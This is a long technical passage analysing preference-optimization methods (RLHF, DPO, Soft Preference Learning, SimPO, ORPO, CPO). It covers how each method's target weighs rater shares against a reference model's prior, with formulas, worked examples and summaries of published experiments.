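The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) · ln π_ref(y), is high when the trained model often gives responses that are improbable under the reference model. Penalizing it pulls the model toward the reference. H(π) is the entropy again, and rewarding it keeps the output varied. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each quantity its own weight. Training maximizes

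expected reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

With two responses, the target is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary RLHF and DPO target.

The exponent 1/α controls how much the target amplifies the raters' majority. At α = 1 the target uses the raters' odds unchanged, and at α = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power. The exponent β/α controls how strongly the reference model's odds count. At β/α = 1 they count in full, and at β/α = 0.1 reference odds of 100 to 1 count as only 1.6 to 1.

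The table shows A's share of the target in the earlier example, where the reference odds are 1 to 100 against A.

| α | β | 50% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 1.0% | 36.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 43.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 38.7% | 48.6% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 60% | 90% |

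When raters split evenly, A gets 38.7% with α = 1 and β = 0.1, compared with 1% under ordinary RLHF. Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, weighted by the reference model. The weighting still has some effect, since A gets 48.6% when 60% of raters prefer it. Matching A's share exactly to the share of raters who prefer it requires β = 0, which restores Xiao and colleagues' original entropy objective.

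In log-odds, the target is

ln(target odds) = (1/α) · [ β · ln(reference odds) + ln(preference odds) ]

Changing α scales the whole expression, so it cannot change which response the target gives more often. That depends on β. In the 60:40 column, raising α from 0.1 to 1 brings A's share of responses closer to half, but at β = 0.1 no value of α can take it past half. Raising α therefore makes a model less one-sided without giving the raters more weight relative to the reference model.

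Slocum and colleagues trained SPL models with a modified DPO loss that multiplies the trained model's log-odds by α and the reference model's by β. They compared these models with DPO models sampled at various temperatures. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities for each token, while the ratio α/β acts like a temperature on whole responses. In the chat experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a public preference dataset and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of quality with three of diversity, and SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with temperature sampling in all nine combinations. Three refinements of temperature sampling narrowed the gap, but SPL still beat all three in six of the nine.

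They also sampled 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test and had another language model rate how strongly each response agreed with the statement. SPL at α/β = 2 produced a wider spread of positions than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO reached a similar spread at temperature 1.4, but its text broke down into fragments of code and random words. The experiment did not compare the positions with those of any population, so it does not show whether the wider spread is representative.

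In mathematics, variety helps when a model can make many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 58.3% within 128 attempts, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. DPO did better on easy problems with a single attempt (34.2% to 24.3%), and it was still ahead on problems of medium difficulty at 128 attempts. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and α = 1, and that quality declined at high values of α.

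These runs show that a developer can soften a model's output without ruining its text. But they all kept β at 0.1, so they don't show what happens when the reference model is given less weight relative to the raters.

### Average welfare instead of matching shares

Preference matching is not the only way to judge a method. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well it serves users on average. In their setup, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and users can differ completely from one another. When a user compares two responses, the chance of preferring A follows a Bradley-Terry model based on that user's own utilities:

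P(user prefers A to B) = σ( s · (u(A) − u(B)) )

The parameter s measures how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. (The paper's symbol for s is β, but s is unrelated to the penalty weight.) If a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

A method's distortion is the best average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of the achievable utility. Here the permitted models are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. This limit replaces the usual KL penalty, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent.

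Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison, even with infinitely many users. Suppose a small minority gets a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from the others, while the majority gets nothing from A and a tiny utility from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50:50, and the data don't show that A has by far the highest average utility. The minority's strong preference is only partly visible because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time. For large s, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. At s = 4.6, the exact limit is about 2.34.

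Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. Its goal is a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with those of any other permitted model, and it doesn't reduce preferences to a single reward for each response. RLHF and DPO, which Gölz and colleagues treat as equivalent, do worse. Without a constraint on the divergence, their distortion is between roughly s and s² for large s. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in s, and if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, it has no bound.

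The exponential result comes from a case with three responses. A large majority gets a utility of 1 from C, 1/s from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. The comparison data contain mostly C, so the reward model learns about A and B almost entirely from how often they lose to C. B loses slightly less often because the minority strongly prefers it, so it gets a higher reward than A. The reference model almost never produces C, and the limit on divergence keeps C rare during training but allows any split between A and B. RLHF therefore puts nearly all the probability on B, which gives the majority no utility.

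This case requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference model, as most did in InstructGPT. The result is more relevant to a developer who takes preference pairs from other models.

The example also shows that distortion compares methods only within the limit on divergence from the reference model and ignores the utility lost to that limit. At s = 4.6, the best permitted model gives almost only A, for an average utility of roughly 0.22. C would give nearly 1, but no permitted model can produce it often, so a method that reaches 0.22 counts as perfect. If the limit were zero, only the reference model itself would qualify, and every method would have a distortion of 1, however poor that model was. The good result for Nash learning therefore does not show that the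 reference model's pull is harmless.

High average welfare and preference matching can also conflict. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without any penalty or limit, Nash learning puts all the probability on a response that beats every other response by a majority. The model would then give only that response, even if it had just 51% support against each rival.

### Should a model reproduce the raters' shares?

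Calling the reference model's contribution a bias assumes that the raters' shares are the right answer. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Some disagreement among raters is error. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each rater recognizes it 80% of the time. A preference-matching model would be wrong in 20% of its responses, while a model that matched the sharpened target at β = 0.1, with a neutral reference model, would be wrong about once in a million. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating a majority can remove random mistakes, as a majority vote does. They cite a 37% disagreement rate in one of their training datasets and say much of it is thought to be noise.

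Standard data cannot separate noise from real disagreement, because a single comparison per rater does not show how strongly that rater feels. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater can distinguish indifference from firm division under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. They also report that many developers reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote before training. This discards the shares that preference matching is supposed to reproduce.

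Raters don't represent the whole population either. Xiao and colleagues accept that a team of raters may have biases, and InstructGPT's training relied on about 40 contractors. Matching their shares exactly would give a few dozen people an influence over contested questions that nobody intended. The reference model draws on text by far more people, but it isn't representative either, because people who publish a lot online are overrepresented in pretraining data and the contractors who write the SFT examples are another small group.

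The data are also sparse. Halpern and colleagues note that a preference model has to generalize from the responses, prompts and raters in the data to new ones. This requires information beyond the data, and without a reference model to supply it, a language model can produce nonsense, as OPT-1.3B did under the pure entropy objective. The case for a prior is strong for grammar, coherence and general knowledge.

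But sparse data cannot justify the way RLHF weights this prior. In ordinary statistics, a prior loses influence as data accumulate. Suppose an analyst starts with a belief worth 100 imaginary raters, one of whom prefers A. If 10 real raters then split 6 to 4 in favour of A, the estimate of A's support is 6.4%. If 10,000 raters split 6,000 to 4,000, it is 59.4%. With reference odds of 1 to 100 and β at 0.1, the RLHF target for A is 36.6% in both cases, because β does not depend on the number of raters. In Korbak, Perez and Buckley's Bayesian reading, the prior is over which response to give, so the formula does not include the number of raters. A developer who wants the prior only as a substitute for missing data would have to reduce its weight on questions that many raters have judged.

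Finally, matching shares is the wrong aim for many questions. Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. If 30% of raters prefer a false statement about vaccines, few people would want the model to make it 30% of the time. Matching shares can also be unhelpful on matters of opinion, because a user who asks once gets only one response. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. A preference-matching model would recommend lower taxes to one user in ten, and that user would learn nothing about the other views. A model might serve everyone better by always describing the main positions and how much support each has.

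These replies weaken the claim that any departure from the raters' shares is a bias, but they do not show that the reference model's stances are a good correction. The remedy for noisy raters is more judgements or a majority vote, and the remedy for unrepresentative raters is a better sample. In either case, pulling the result toward the reference model helps only if its stances happen to be closer than the raters' to the truth or to the population's views.

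### Who chose the prior

Statisticians are expected to state and defend their priors. In preference optimization, developers choose the reference model for technical reasons, and its stances on contested questions are a by-product of the pretraining text and the SFT examples. The contractors who write those examples may endorse each one, but they do not decide how often the SFT model should support a policy. Developers could measure the model's stances before preference optimization and decide whether they are acceptable, but the standard procedure does not include this step.

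The KL penalty makes it hard to keep the useful part of the prior and drop the rest, because it treats a change of stance like any other change in probability. Mathematically, though, the two come apart. If every response has exactly one stance, the divergence splits into a term for stances and a term for wording:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL between the stance distributions + average KL within each stance

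A developer could keep the penalty within each stance, which preserves fluent and well-informed writing, but replace the reference model's distribution over stances with a deliberately chosen one. This would require a reliable way to classify stances and a list of the questions to which the chosen distribution applies.

### Several reference models

Another way to make the choice openly is to use more than one reference model. A developer could, for example, train several SFT models on examples from different groups of people and penalize departures from all of them. With reference models π_1, π_2 and so on, and a penalty weight β_i for each, training maximizes

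expected reward − Σ β_i · KL(π ‖ π_i)

The derivation is the same as for one reference model, except that the logarithms of the reference probabilities add up according to their weights. With β as the sum of all the β_i, the target is

π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^(β_1/β) · π_2(y)^(β_2/β) · … · exp(r(y)/β)

A weighted geometric mean of the reference models' probabilities replaces the single reference probability. Suppose one reference model gives A and B odds of 1 to 100, another gives them 4 to 1, and the two have equal weight. The combined odds are the square root of 4/100, or 1 to 5. If the raters split evenly, A gets 16.7% of the target.

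With a geometric mean, any one reference model can nearly rule out a response. If one model gives a response zero probability, so does the target, however common the response is under the others. This may suit dangerous instructions, which a developer wants to exclude if any group would exclude them, but it is a poor rule for minority opinions. The alternative is to average the models' probabilities and use the mixture as a single reference model. In the same example, A then gets 40.5%, and a response keeps some probability if any of the models gives it some.

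Either way, somebody has to choose the models and their weights, and people can argue about both. Models that share a stance can word it very differently, and a geometric mean reduces the probability of any text that only one of them tends to produce. This favors a stance that all the groups express in similar words over one that each group expresses in its own way. Anyone asked to approve the combination would therefore need to see how often its outputs support each position, as well as the weights.

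## What SimPO and ORPO put in the reference model's place

A developer can leave the reference model out of the loss instead of choosing a better one. SimPO and ORPO both do this, as does contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a related method from machine translation. The target still depends on more than the raters' preferences. SimPO replaces the reference model with a convention about which responses count as equally probable when raters have no preference between them. ORPO and CPO train the model to imitate the chosen responses, so the target also reflects the leanings of whoever wrote them.

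### The SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to address a mismatch between DPO's reward and how a model generates text. DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but a trained model generates text from its own probabilities alone. A chosen response can therefore have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one and still be less probable. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

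SimPO uses this average as the reward. With |y| as the number of tokens in a response,

r(y) = (β/|y|) · ln π(y)

and the loss for one preference pair is

−ln σ( (β/|chosen|) · ln π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · ln π(rejected) − γ )

Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0. At β = 2, their rewards are −1.6 and −2.0, so the chosen response leads by 0.4. This is less than a margin of γ = 1, which raises the loss to 1.04, compared with 0.51 without a margin. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

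In SimPO, β only scales the reward and does not keep the model close to a reference model. SimPO's β values are much larger than the 0.1 common in DPO, but they multiply the response's log-probability divided by its length, while DPO's β multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, β = 2 in SimPO multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, which is at the low end of the usual range for DPO.

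The margin also exaggerates the majority's preference when raters disagree. If 60% of them prefer A to B, the average loss without a margin is lowest when A's reward is 0.405 higher than B's. With γ = 1, the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.73, which is what a 68:32 preference would produce without a margin. With γ = 1.5, the difference matches a 74:26 preference. If the raters split evenly, the loss is lowest at a difference of zero for every γ, so the margin doesn't favor either response.

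### Dropping the reference model means assuming a uniform one

Leaving out the margin and the division by length makes it easier to see what removing the reference model does. Without its reference terms, the DPO loss is

−ln σ( β · ln π(chosen) − β · ln π(rejected) )

The reference terms would also cancel if the reference model gave both responses the same probability. Dropping them is therefore the same as using a uniform reference model, which gives the same probability to every possible response up to some maximum length.

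Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that this loss has the same target as an objective that maximizes

expected reward + β · H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's distribution. This is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Their proof follows the derivation of DPO, with the entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty.

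The link with a uniform reference model is also easy to check directly. If there are N possible responses, then

KL(π ‖ uniform) = ln N − H(π)

Since ln N is constant, penalizing departure from the uniform distribution is the same as rewarding entropy. At β = 1, the objective is the one Xiao and colleagues proposed for preference matching.

For two responses, the target becomes

ln(target odds) = (1/β) · ln(preference odds)

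If 60% of raters prefer A, A gets 60% of the target at β = 1 and about 98% at β = 0.1. With the earlier reference model, which favoured B by 100 to 1, A got 1.5% and 36.6% at the same values of β. Now the response that most raters prefer always gets the larger share, and if raters are evenly split, so is the target.

A small β still exaggerates the majority, and in SimPO the exaggeration can be extreme. For two 200-token responses at β = 2, the target raises the raters' odds to the hundredth power, even before the margin is applied. A 60:40 preference becomes odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1. SimPO removes the reference model's odds from the target, but the target still doesn't match the raters' shares.

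The offline loss compares only responses in the dataset, which all came from a person or a working language model, so it mostly avoids the nonsense that Xiao and colleagues got from the pure entropy objective.

For the same reason, the equivalence describes the odds between compared responses better than the model's whole distribution. Nothing in the loss keeps unseen text fluent, so fluency has to come mostly from the initial model and from how the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues observe that reference-free methods still need another form of normalization or regularization, such as SimPO's division by length or ORPO's imitation of chosen responses.

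### The uniform-prior argument in machine translation

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, assumed a uniform reference so that they wouldn't need a second model. DPO has to store two models and run both on every pair, which doubles the memory and the time.

They also offered a theoretical justification. They replaced the SFT reference model with an ideal one, π_w, that matches the distribution of preferred translations. They claimed that the DPO loss with this reference, plus a constant, is never higher than the loss with a uniform reference. Minimizing the uniform loss would therefore lower an upper bound on the loss they wanted to minimize.

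Their proof assumes that π_w gives every chosen translation a probability of one. Every other translation of the same sentence, including the rejected one, must then have a probability of zero. This makes the DPO loss infinite, and the constant infinite with the opposite sign.

A weaker assumption repairs the proof. For one pair, let z be β times the trained model's log-odds for the chosen translation over the rejected one, and let a be the same quantity for π_w. The DPO loss is ln(1 + e^(a−z)). Subtracting a, which does not depend on the trained model, gives

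ln(e^(−a) + e^(−z)) ≤ ln(1 + e^(−z)), provided that a ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the uniform loss, so the bound holds if π_w never gives a rejected translation more probability than the chosen one. That condition is plausible when one translation is clearly better, but not when raters disagree. If some raters choose A over B and others choose B over A, the condition fails unless π_w gives A and B equal probability, because the more probable translation is the rejected one in some pairs.

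Even where the bound holds, it gives no reason to think that training with the uniform loss would produce the same model as DPO with the ideal reference, π_w. DPO would still multiply π_w's odds by a factor from the raters, while the uniform loss uses only that factor.

CPO has a second part, which brings the preferred translations back in. Xu and colleagues require KL(π_w ‖ π) to stay small. Here π_w comes first, so the penalty is large when the trained model rarely produces something common among the preferred translations. (The RLHF penalty is large in the opposite case, when the trained model often produces something that the reference model rarely does.) Nobody can calculate π_w, but the chosen translations serve as samples from it, and the constraint reduces to ordinary imitation of those samples. The CPO loss is

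−ln σ( β · ln π(chosen) − β · ln π(rejected) ) − ln π(chosen)

Because of the imitation term, it matters who wrote the translations. For each source sentence, Xu and colleagues collected a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA-13B-LoRA, the translation model they were fine-tuning. Two automatic evaluators scored all three. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. In the data for English and German, ALMA supplied 46% of the translations, GPT-4 37% and people 17%, so although the loss had no reference model, much of the training data came from the model being trained.

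### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The uniform-reference argument alone does not explain why SimPO divides by length. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives SimPO from the entropy objective by letting the temperature, which is the weight on entropy, depend on length.

They begin with a constant temperature α and solve the objective as Liu and colleagues did, obtaining

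r(y) = α · ln π(y) + α · ln Z

Comparing two responses cancels the term with Z. Replacing α with β/|y| and adding the margin γ then gives the SimPO loss.

The order of these steps matters because the terms α · ln Z are equal only if both responses have the same temperature. If one response has 100 tokens and the other 200, their temperatures are β/100 and β/200, and the terms no longer cancel.

Putting the length-dependent temperature into the objective from the outset avoids this problem. Training then maximizes

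Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − (β/|y|) · ln π(y) ]

At the optimum, shifting a little probability between responses cannot improve the objective, so its derivative with respect to π(y) must equal the same constant c for every response:

r(y) − (β/|y|) · ln π(y) − β/|y| = c

The extra β/|y| comes from differentiating π(y) · ln π(y). Subtracting the equation for B from the one for A removes c and leaves

r(A) − r(B) = (β/|A|) · ln π(A) − (β/|B|) · ln π(B) + β · (1/|A| − 1/|B|)

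The SimPO reward difference therefore omits the term β(1/|A| − 1/|B|), which is zero if the temperature is constant or the responses have the same length. With β = 2, the term is only 0.01 for responses of 100 and 200 tokens, far below the usual margin. For responses of 5 and 50 tokens it is 0.36, which is not negligible. Çağatan and Akgün's derivation is a good approximation for long responses but a poor one when either response is only a few words long.

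Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the margin, which the entropy objective does not produce, may partly replace the reference model. DPO subtracts β · ln(π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)) from each comparison, which acts as a margin that varies from pair to pair. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters, the average log-ratio in each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a fixed margin might have a similar effect.

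For stances, though, the average hides which one the reference model favours. In the 1-to-100 example at β = 0.1, DPO's margin is −0.46 when A is the chosen response and +0.46 when B is. The reference model's preference for B enters the loss through this difference in sign. SimPO subtracts the same γ in both cases, which may help to stabilize training but doesn't reflect that preference.

### Equal rewards at different lengths

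When raters split evenly between two responses, the two have the same reward. Under a uniform reference, they must also have the same total probability. Suppose one has 100 tokens, the other has 200, and both have a total log-probability of −100. The average per token is −1 in the shorter response and −0.5 in the longer one, so the model must give a typical token a probability of 37% in the shorter response and 61% in the longer one, just because of the difference in length. Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long responses, and they found that SimPO without the division by length produced longer and worse text.

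With the division, equal rewards require equal average log-probabilities per token (apart from the small term above). If both responses average −1 per token, their total log-probabilities are −100 and −200. The target therefore makes the shorter response e^100 times as probable as the longer one, even though the raters had no preference between them.

This does not necessarily make the model's answers shorter, because there are many more possible long responses than short ones. If about 2.7 tokens would continue the text equally well at each step, there would be e^100 times as many good responses of 200 tokens as of 100 tokens, and the two lengths would receive the same total probability. SimPO's neutral distribution is similar to a model that chooses evenly among a limited set of tokens at each step, whereas a uniform reference chooses evenly among complete responses.

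The two conventions can divide probability between stances differently. If arguments against a policy usually need twice as many words as arguments for it, each stance's total probability depends on how many good essays exist at each length and how the loss weights them. Raters who compared pairs of essays did not express a view on either factor.

### The ORPO loss

ORPO also works with averages over tokens. For each response, let

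p(y) = exp( (1/|y|) · ln π(y) )

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens. The method calls p(y)/(1 − p(y)) the odds of the response, which are unrelated to the preference odds and reference odds used so far. The loss for a pair is

−ln p(chosen) − λ · ln σ( ln odds(chosen) − ln odds(rejected) )

The part before λ trains the model to imitate the chosen response, as SFT would. The rest rewards it for giving the chosen response higher odds than the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of this odds-ratio term.

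*ORPO* motivates its odds-ratio term with a small experiment that fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the chosen ones. Imitating the chosen responses had taught the model to write the right general kind of dialogue, but the training did not penalize the style that raters disliked.

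The ORPO paper concludes that fine-tuning needs only a mild penalty on rejected responses. It uses the odds ratio rather than the probability ratio because, according to its analysis, the probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly while the model is still learning the domain.

Because ORPO's loss includes imitation, training can start from a pretrained model without a separate SFT stage. ORPO therefore doesn't need an SFT model for either of its usual roles, as the reference or as the starting point.

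The imitation term outweighs the odds-ratio term at the values of λ that the team used for its chat models, which were 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. For a pair with p(chosen) = 0.5 and p(rejected) = 0.4, the imitation term is 0.69, while the odds-ratio term is only 0.05 when weighted by λ = 0.1. The slopes, which matter more for training than the values, show the same imbalance. A small increase in the chosen response's average log-probability lowers the imitation term 12.5 times as fast as the weighted odds-ratio term at λ = 0.1, and 5 times as fast at λ = 0.25.

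### Where the imitation term points

With unlimited data, a model trained only to imitate the chosen responses minimizes its loss by reproducing their distribution. That distribution depends on both what the raters chose and what they had to choose from. ORPO averages over tokens, which gives short responses somewhat more weight, so the example below assumes equal lengths.

Suppose a language model writes both candidates for each pair independently and takes stance A with probability q. If a share s of raters prefers A whenever the two candidates differ in stance, then

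A's share of chosen responses = q² + 2q(1 − q) · s

If the generator has the same odds as the earlier reference model, 1 to 100 against A, then q is about 1%. If 60% of raters prefer A, stance A makes up about 1.2% of the chosen responses. In 98% of the pairs, both candidates take stance B, so the model learns to imitate B whichever one the raters choose. Even if every rater preferred A, its share of the chosen responses would be only 2%.

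The table compares this result with the target of DPO and with the target under a uniform reference.

| A's share of the target | 50% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1, reference odds of 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 36.6% | over 99.9% |
| Uniform reference, β = 1 | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Uniform reference, β = 0.1 | 50% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| Imitation of chosen responses, generator odds of 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

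When raters split evenly, imitation reproduces the generator's share exactly, just as DPO reproduces the reference model's. When raters favor one answer, imitation can keep the target closer to the old distribution than the KL penalty would. In the 60:40 case, RLHF would need a β of about 2.2, over 20 times DPO's default, to keep A at 1.2%.

ORPO's odds-ratio term adds only a little to A's share, because few pairs contain both stances and the term has a low weight. In a simplified case where each stance is a single one-token answer and pairs with matching stances stay in the data, minimizing the whole loss gives A 1.4% at λ = 0.1 and 1.8% at λ = 0.25. The figures would differ for long responses, but the increase would be small for similar reasons.

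The ORPO paper filters out pairs of identical responses. Two essays with the same stance rarely match word for word, so this filter would keep most same-stance pairs. If each stance had only one possible wording, the filter would leave only pairs of A against B, and A would make up 60% of the chosen responses.

Collecting more candidates gives raters more influence. If they choose the best of four and all prefer A, A makes up 3.9% of the chosen responses. A developer could also request equal numbers of responses for each stance. This would set q to 50%, and if 60% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A 55% of the chosen responses. The developer would then be choosing the mix of candidates deliberately, much like choosing a reference model.

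### Who writes the candidates

Other language models often write the responses in preference datasets. The ORPO team trained its chat models on UltraFeedback. Liu and colleagues explain that four language models answered each prompt in this dataset, and GPT-4 scored their answers. The commonly used version takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and picks the rejected one at random from the other three. Liu and colleagues describe training on this dataset as distillation from more capable models, in contrast to learning directly from human feedback.

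An ORPO model trained on these pairs imitates the stances of the models that wrote the answers, filtered through GPT-4's judgements. Those models have their own pretraining data and may have gone through preference optimization with a reference model. If so, those reference models can still affect the ORPO model through the answers, even though ORPO's loss doesn't include one.

SimPO has no imitation term, so the generator's odds do not enter its target, but they do determine which comparisons are available. In one of their two setups, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, and an automatic ranking model picked the best and the worst. If the sampled model took stance A in 1% of its responses, fewer than 5% of prompts would have a candidate with stance A. For most prompts, A's share would depend on the starting point and on how the network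 generalizes, as it does under DPO.

In that setup, Meng and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and they say it is unclear whether these had gone through only SFT or the full RLHF procedure. A KL penalty may therefore already have shaped the models before SimPO began. In their other setup, they trained the SFT model themselves on public data, so its training after pretraining is known, but SimPO still starts from that model.

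CPO combines both kinds of influence. Its comparison term treats all responses as equal apart from the raters' preferences, while its imitation term pulls the model toward whoever wrote the chosen responses. CPO gives both terms a weight of one. ORPO also gives its imitation term a weight of one, but multiplies its odds-ratio term by a small λ.

An experiment could distinguish these dependences by changing only the generator. With each method, a developer would train twice from the same model with the same raters, using candidates that favour A in one run and B in the other. Both datasets would need plenty of comparisons between the two stances. The model trained with ORPO should shift toward the stance that its candidates favour. SimPO's target for the compared responses would be the same in both runs, so a large difference between the resulting models' stances would have to come from limits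 of the data or the training process.

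## Experiments that change the reference model or its weight

A researcher can measure how much the reference model contributes by changing either β or the reference model while keeping the starting model and the preference pairs fixed. Most researchers who have done this wanted better chat models, so they measured the quality of answers rather than the stances expressed in them. Their results still show how much of the reference model's probabilities remains after training. A 2026 experiment with signatures also traces one slight tendency from the reference model to the trained model.

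### Changing β

Liu and colleagues ran an early controlled study on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. They trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback with different values of β, using the original SFT model as the reference. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of about 800 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

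They also checked how the models ranked held-out preference pairs. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if the chosen response has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The model's own probabilities rank it correctly if the chosen response is more probable.

| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: implicit reward correct | Mistral: own probabilities correct | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: implicit reward correct | Tulu 2: own probabilities correct |
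|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 | – | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.38 | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 9.96 | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.46 | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.86 | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Mistral scored best at β = 0.01 and Tulu 2 at 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier developers had used for both. At 0.005 Mistral got worse and Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text. A smaller model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, also did best at 0.02 and broke down at 0.001. The scores do not change smoothly with β, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but all three models gained from a weaker pull toward the reference and failed or got worse when it became too weak. (At its best β, DPO also beat the losses without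 a reference model that Liu and colleagues tried.)

The breakdown seems to begin with individual tokens. As β fell, the probabilities of a small set of tokens moved far from their reference values, some by 10 nats on average, a factor of about 22,000. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and answers grew longer. DPO's constraint applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent an extreme change in one token's probability.

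### Learning a preference without reversing the ranking

At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. So in at least 22% of pairs, training increased the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, but the rejected response remained more probable.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues had described the same pattern in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). They found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses, and they attributed this partly to the reference model's own poor rankings. The results in the table are consistent with this finding, since DPO at β = 0.1 raised Mistral's accuracy by only six percentage points over the SFT model's 43.5%.

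A smaller β produced more reversals. When β fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the accuracy of Mistral's implicit reward rose by less than five points, while the accuracy of its own probabilities rose by 21. The models learned the direction of the preferences about equally well at every β, but they moved farther from the reference model when β was smaller. The formula for the target predicts this, because a smaller β gives the raters more weight.

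Response length makes these percentages a poor measure of disagreement about content. The SFT models ranked the pairs worse than chance, probably because the chosen responses were often longer. If a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and both average −0.7 nats per token, the chosen response's log-probability is 70 nats lower because of length alone. To reverse that at β = 0.1, the difference in implicit rewards would have to reach 7, which corresponds to a 99.9% preference. At β = 0.005, it would have to reach only 0.35, a 59% preference. Mistral's average answer grew from 205 tokens to 359 after DPO at β = 0.01, which is consistent with training partly reversing a ranking by length.

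So the 49.5% does not mean that Mistral still favored the rejected answer on half of the questions. Mistral ranked the most pairs correctly at β = 0.005, where its AlpacaEval score was the lowest of the five runs, so better rankings did not mean better answers either. Some later experiments avoid the problem of length by measuring political stances directly.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

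Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trace the gap between the two rankings to the size of DPO's training steps. Let Δ be the log-odds that a model gives the chosen response over the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is −ln σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), where Δ_θ belongs to the trained model and Δ_ref to the reference model. How hard the loss pushes on Δ_θ is proportional to

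w = σ( −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

The weight w is one half when the trained model and the reference model give the same odds. It approaches one as the trained model's odds fall further below the reference model's, and zero as they rise further above.

In Yuan and colleagues' example, β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and Δ_θ is −1. The trained model still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. But Δ_θ is already 2 nats higher than Δ_ref, so w has fallen to 0.12. Without a reference model in the loss, the weight would be 0.73. They call this "premature satisfaction". On the UltraFeedback training pairs, even a reference model that they had already trained with SimPO preferred the rejected response about 45% of the time.

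Their direct comparison used β = 0.01, where the reference model has less effect than the example suggests. With Δ_ref at −30 and Δ_θ at −10, w would be 0.45 with the reference model and 0.52 without it. The difference becomes large only when the log-odds reach hundreds of nats. They also computed the 45% from total probabilities without correcting for length, so it includes pairs in which the chosen response was less probable mainly because it was longer.

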